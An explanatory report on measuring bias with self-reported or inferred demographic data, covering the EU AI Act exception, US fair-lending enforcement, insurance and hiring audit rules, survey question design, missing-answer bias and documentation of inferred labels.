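The EU's AI Act requires the developers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, to look for bias. To do so, they may need data on ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR would normally stop them from using. The act therefore contains an exception, which originally covered only these developers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems. So an employer can test the recruitment software it has bought instead of relying on the company that made it.

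Use of the exception must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. EU data protection bodies had asked lawmakers in January to keep that standard, according to the National Law Review. An organisation must also meet six conditions:

1. It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
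3. It restricts access to authorised people and keeps a record of that access.
4. It doesn't pass the data to anyone else or let them see it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
6. It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The first condition doesn't clearly favour inference over asking. If inferred ethnicity is sensitive data, a company can't present it as the "other data" that makes sensitive data unnecessary. Inaccurate labels are also hard to defend as necessary if the company can't use them to detect the bias. One surname tool identified only 17 per cent of Black voters in North Carolina, so it would be a weak choice for checking how software treats Black people.

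The fourth condition could cause trouble for anyone who sends names to an outside service. Names alone may not be sensitive, but a request to infer ethnicity from them is harder to separate from the ethnicity inferred. Running the tool in-house avoids the problem. In *Who Gets Counted?*, the offline model Qwen gave identical labels when the researchers repeated its test on 2,000 voters, though it was less accurate than Gemini.

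For ordinary AI systems, Article 4a permits a bias test but doesn't require one. It also doesn't cover a researcher who wants to count authors by ethnicity without testing any AI system.

### Lending in the United States

American lending law forbids discrimination but also limits the data needed to detect it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, among other characteristics. Its implementing rules, Regulation B, generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race for loans other than mortgages, which makes it harder for loan officers to hold an applicant's race against them.

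That protection works only against deliberate discrimination. Without meaning to discriminate, a lender might set a minimum loan size that has no good business reason and excludes far more Black applicants than White ones. American lawyers call this *disparate impact*. Nobody can detect it without comparing groups, and the restriction on asking about race makes that comparison harder.

For mortgages, by contrast, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* notes. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, federal rules have long required loan officers to infer their race, as BISG does, and record it on the basis of "visual observation or surname".

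Car lenders had no such records, so regulators inferred race. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department brought a case against Ally, which financed loans arranged by car dealers and let the dealers add a markup to the interest rate. The government alleged that, as a result, more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid more than White ones. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty. Similar cases followed until 2016.

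The bureau published its version of BISG in 2014, so lenders could apply it to their own loans and dispute the results, but publishing the method did not make its estimates right. Even a good estimate of the total harm couldn't identify every borrower who deserved a payment. Congress cancelled the bureau's guidance on car lending in 2018, but that did not undo the Ally settlement.

Since then, federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In November 2025, the bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B and narrowing two other protections. It had carried out the rollback by mid-2026, when it also withdrew advice on credit programmes for underserved communities, as reported in Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't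 enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Courts may still reverse the bureau's changes. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October, according to a press release from one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such challenge.

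The rollback removes only one of the reasons to infer borrowers' race. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and a gap between groups can be part of the evidence for it. Some state laws also prohibit disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and a regulator can't overturn that decision.

### Insurance and hiring

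Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms. In 2023 its insurance regulator published draft rules for testing life insurance. Insurers would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, then compare approval rates and premiums between racial groups. A statistically significant difference of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates would lead to further tests. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* still described the rules as a draft in March 2026.

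A fixed threshold is risky when insurers infer race, because wrong labels can shrink or exaggerate a gap. In that study, the mixing of groups alone shrank the premium gap for Black voters by 36 per cent. If an approval gap of 7 points shrank by the same proportion, the insurer would measure 4.5 points, below the 5-point threshold, and stop testing. A gap smaller than 5 points could also appear to exceed the threshold. Colorado could reduce both risks by having insurers compare the inferred labels with some applicants' own answers.

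In New York City, by contrast, auditors of automated hiring tools can't use imputed or inferred demographic data, according to guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that rely heavily on these tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If an employer has too little self-reported data of its own, the auditor may use data from other employers that use the same tool, or test data.

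This rule avoids the false precision of inferred labels, but the audit can still be unsound. The comparison excludes applicants who don't state their race or sex, and the employer only has to publish how many there were. If 70 per cent of applicants decline to answer, the published ratios describe the other 30 per cent. If the audit uses another employer's data, those applicants may also differ from this employer's.

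The different positions make more sense given what each business may ask. An American employer can invite applicants to state their race and sex if it keeps the answers from the people doing the hiring, but a car lender generally can't ask borrowers for this information. A ban on inference in car lending would have left regulators with almost no way to compare racial groups, whereas in hiring it gives employers a reason to ask applicants directly.

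### Questions people can answer

Asking people produces better data only if the answer options describe them. A form should ask about gender and about being transgender in separate questions, as Lockhart and colleagues did. A single list of "man", "woman", "non-binary" and "transgender" would force a transgender woman to choose between two true answers, and the data would undercount either women or transgender people.

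The question about being transgender needs simple wording, because even rare misunderstandings can greatly inflate the count of a small group. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether the gender people identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people, or 0.5 per cent, answered no, and 6 per cent left the question blank. The statistics office later accepted that some people, particularly those with weaker English, may have misunderstood the question. Suppose 5 people in 1,000 are transgender and all answer correctly, but 4 of the other 995 choose the wrong answer. The census would then record 9 people as transgender, 4 of them wrongly.

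Any list of categories will leave some people out, so each question needs a write-in option. Someone has to read the written answers and decide how to count them. Collecting them achieves little if the analyst discards them or moves them all to "Other".

Race questions should also let people choose several options. In the 2020 US census, 10 per cent of the population reported more than one race. If 60 respondents choose only "Asian" and 15 choose both "Asian" and "White", the number of Asian respondents is 60 or 75, depending on the definition. The analyst can publish both figures, but can't recover the second if the form allowed only one answer.

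Organisations also need a reason to ask. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that customers don't have to disclose their gender identity to buy a train ticket, according to Agence Europe's *A customer’s gender identity is not necessary for purchase*. The French railway company SNCF Connect had made customers choose a title, "Monsieur" or "Madame". Checking whether an employer hires women and men fairly is a much better reason to ask, but it doesn't justify asking every applicant about everything.

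British public bodies face the same tension, because they must consider how their policies affect different groups and often need data to do so. The EHRC's *Public sector equality duty and data protection*, guidance from Britain's equality regulator, tells them to collect the minimum data they need and consider whether they could get the same results with less risk to privacy. For example, a body that needs to know only whether a service reaches women has no reason to ask its users about religion.

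The form should explain why the organisation wants the answers, who will see them and when it will delete them. It should offer "Prefer not to say", because a blank may mean only that someone overlooked the question. In Europe, consent must be freely given. Job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, so an employer can't assume that a ticked box is valid consent.

Recruiters should never see the answers. The employer can store them separately from the applications under random codes, let only the auditor match the codes to hiring decisions, and delete the file after the audit. If the employer later wants to use the answers to target training courses or advertisements, it should ask again.

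### The cost of missing answers

Many people don't answer, and the gaps can be large even when the data matter a great deal. In February 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that records gave race or ethnicity for only 52 per cent of the nearly 13 million people vaccinated against COVID-19 in the programme's first month. Of the people whose race or ethnicity was known, 5.4 per cent were Black.

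If the other 48 per cent had the same racial mix, Black people received 5.4 per cent of the vaccinations. But if 10 per cent of the people with missing data were Black, the true figure was 7.6 per cent. Based on the records alone, it could be anywhere between 2.8 and 50.9 per cent. The extremes are implausible, but an error of 2 points is plausible and would matter to a health department deciding where to open clinics. *Who Gets Counted?* cites health research showing that missing self-reports of race have skewed estimates of disparities.

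The reason answers are missing matters as much as how many are missing. In the hiring audit, the employer hired 100 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men. Suppose 80 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men had stated their gender when they applied, with the same percentages among those hired and those rejected. The auditor would then count 80 hires among 400 women and 90 among 300 men, which gives the correct rates of 20 and 30 per cent. The only error would be in the proportion of applicants who were women, which would appear to be 57 per cent instead of 50.

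If the employer asks after making its decisions, rejected applicants have less reason to reply. Suppose 90 per cent of the people it hired answer, along with half of the rejected men but only a quarter of the rejected women. The auditor would count 90 hires among 190 women and 135 among 310 men, which gives hiring rates of 47 and 44 per cent. Although half of all applicants answered, the employer would seem to favour women. The name tool, though inaccurate, would have shown a gap in the right direction.

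The employer can avoid this problem by asking everyone at the application stage. The society can't do that for past speakers, but it can follow up a random sample of those who don't reply. Suppose it writes to 1,000 speakers and 300 reply, of whom 180 are women. It then telephones a random 100 of the other 700 and finds that 40 are women. If 40 per cent of all 700 are women, that adds 280 to the original 180, for a total of 460. The estimate is 46 per cent, compared with 60 per cent from the original replies.

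Follow-up is expensive, and some people will still refuse. If 20 of the 100 speakers refuse and 32 of the other 80 are women, the share of women among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 40 to 54 per cent, even before allowing for sampling error. Refusing is a legitimate answer, and if the society used names to fill the gap, it would be labelling people who chose not to give their gender. Publishing the range is more respectful and, if the name-based labels are inaccurate, may be just as informative.

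### Documenting inferred labels

When someone does infer labels, later users of the dataset have to know how. A column headed "gender" doesn't show whether the labels were self-reported or inferred. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022) reviewed the documentation of datasets about disabled and older people, and recorded whether data on attributes such as age were self-reported, inferred or of unknown origin.

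*Data Cards* (2022) offers a template for documenting datasets, with a section on sensitive attributes. The section separates attributes that the dataset's creators deliberately labelled from those that other people could infer by additional methods. In a list of scientists' names with no gender column, gender belongs in the second group, since anyone can run the names through a name tool. The template also has fields for the source of each attribute, the reason for collecting it and the risks. *Data Cards* reports that documentation was easier to write for a new dataset than for an existing one, which is a good reason to record these details during labelling.

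Reproducing a tool's labels requires knowing its settings as well as its name. In *Who Gets Counted?*, setting the country to China cut Genderize.io's coverage of the Chinese names from 79 to 50 per cent but made its labels 3.3 percentage points more accurate. For a language model, the documentation needs to include the exact model, its settings and the full request. Claude Haiku gave the same labels when the researchers repeated a test on 200 names, but a company can update or withdraw a model that runs on its servers.

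The documentation has to report both coverage and error for each group. Among Chinese names that mostly belong to women, Genderize.io labelled 62 per cent female and Haiku only 10 per cent. But of the names each tool labelled female, 69 per cent of Genderize.io's and 92 per cent of Haiku's mostly belonged to women. Either tool could look better if the documentation gave only one of these measures.

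An entry for the society's list of 3,000 speakers might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | Gender usually associated with the speaker's first name, not the speaker's own answer |
| Tool and settings | Genderize.io, 3 November 2026, no country setting |
| Preparation of names | Titles removed; initials not labelled |
| Cut-off | Probability of at least 0.8 |
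| Coverage | 91% overall; 62% of speakers from Chinese institutions |
| Error, from 500 speakers' own answers | 5% of women and 2% of men overall; 38% and 12% at Chinese institutions |
| Speakers who can't be represented | Non-binary speakers, because the tool has only two labels |
| Unlabelled speakers | Shown as a separate total and never counted as men or women |
| Corrections | Contact address on the society's website; changes appear in the next version |
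| Release | Yearly totals only; individual labels deleted after checking |

The error rates should appear with the number of people used to calculate them, because only a few of the 500 speakers who answered may work at Chinese institutions.

Corrections have to reach people who have already copied the data. The society could number each version and list the changes without naming the people concerned, so that users of an old copy know to replace it. If the society deletes the individual labels, no speaker is left with the wrong gender label, and it can still correct the totals if a speaker tells it their gender.

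Some researchers will want the individual labels to check the work. The society can publish its software and the confusion matrix instead, which is often enough to find a mistake in the method. If reviewers need more, it can let them see the labels, with codes in place of names, under an agreement that forbids copying. Codes offer little protection if the file also contains the year and title of each talk, because anyone with a conference programme could match the labels to the speakers.
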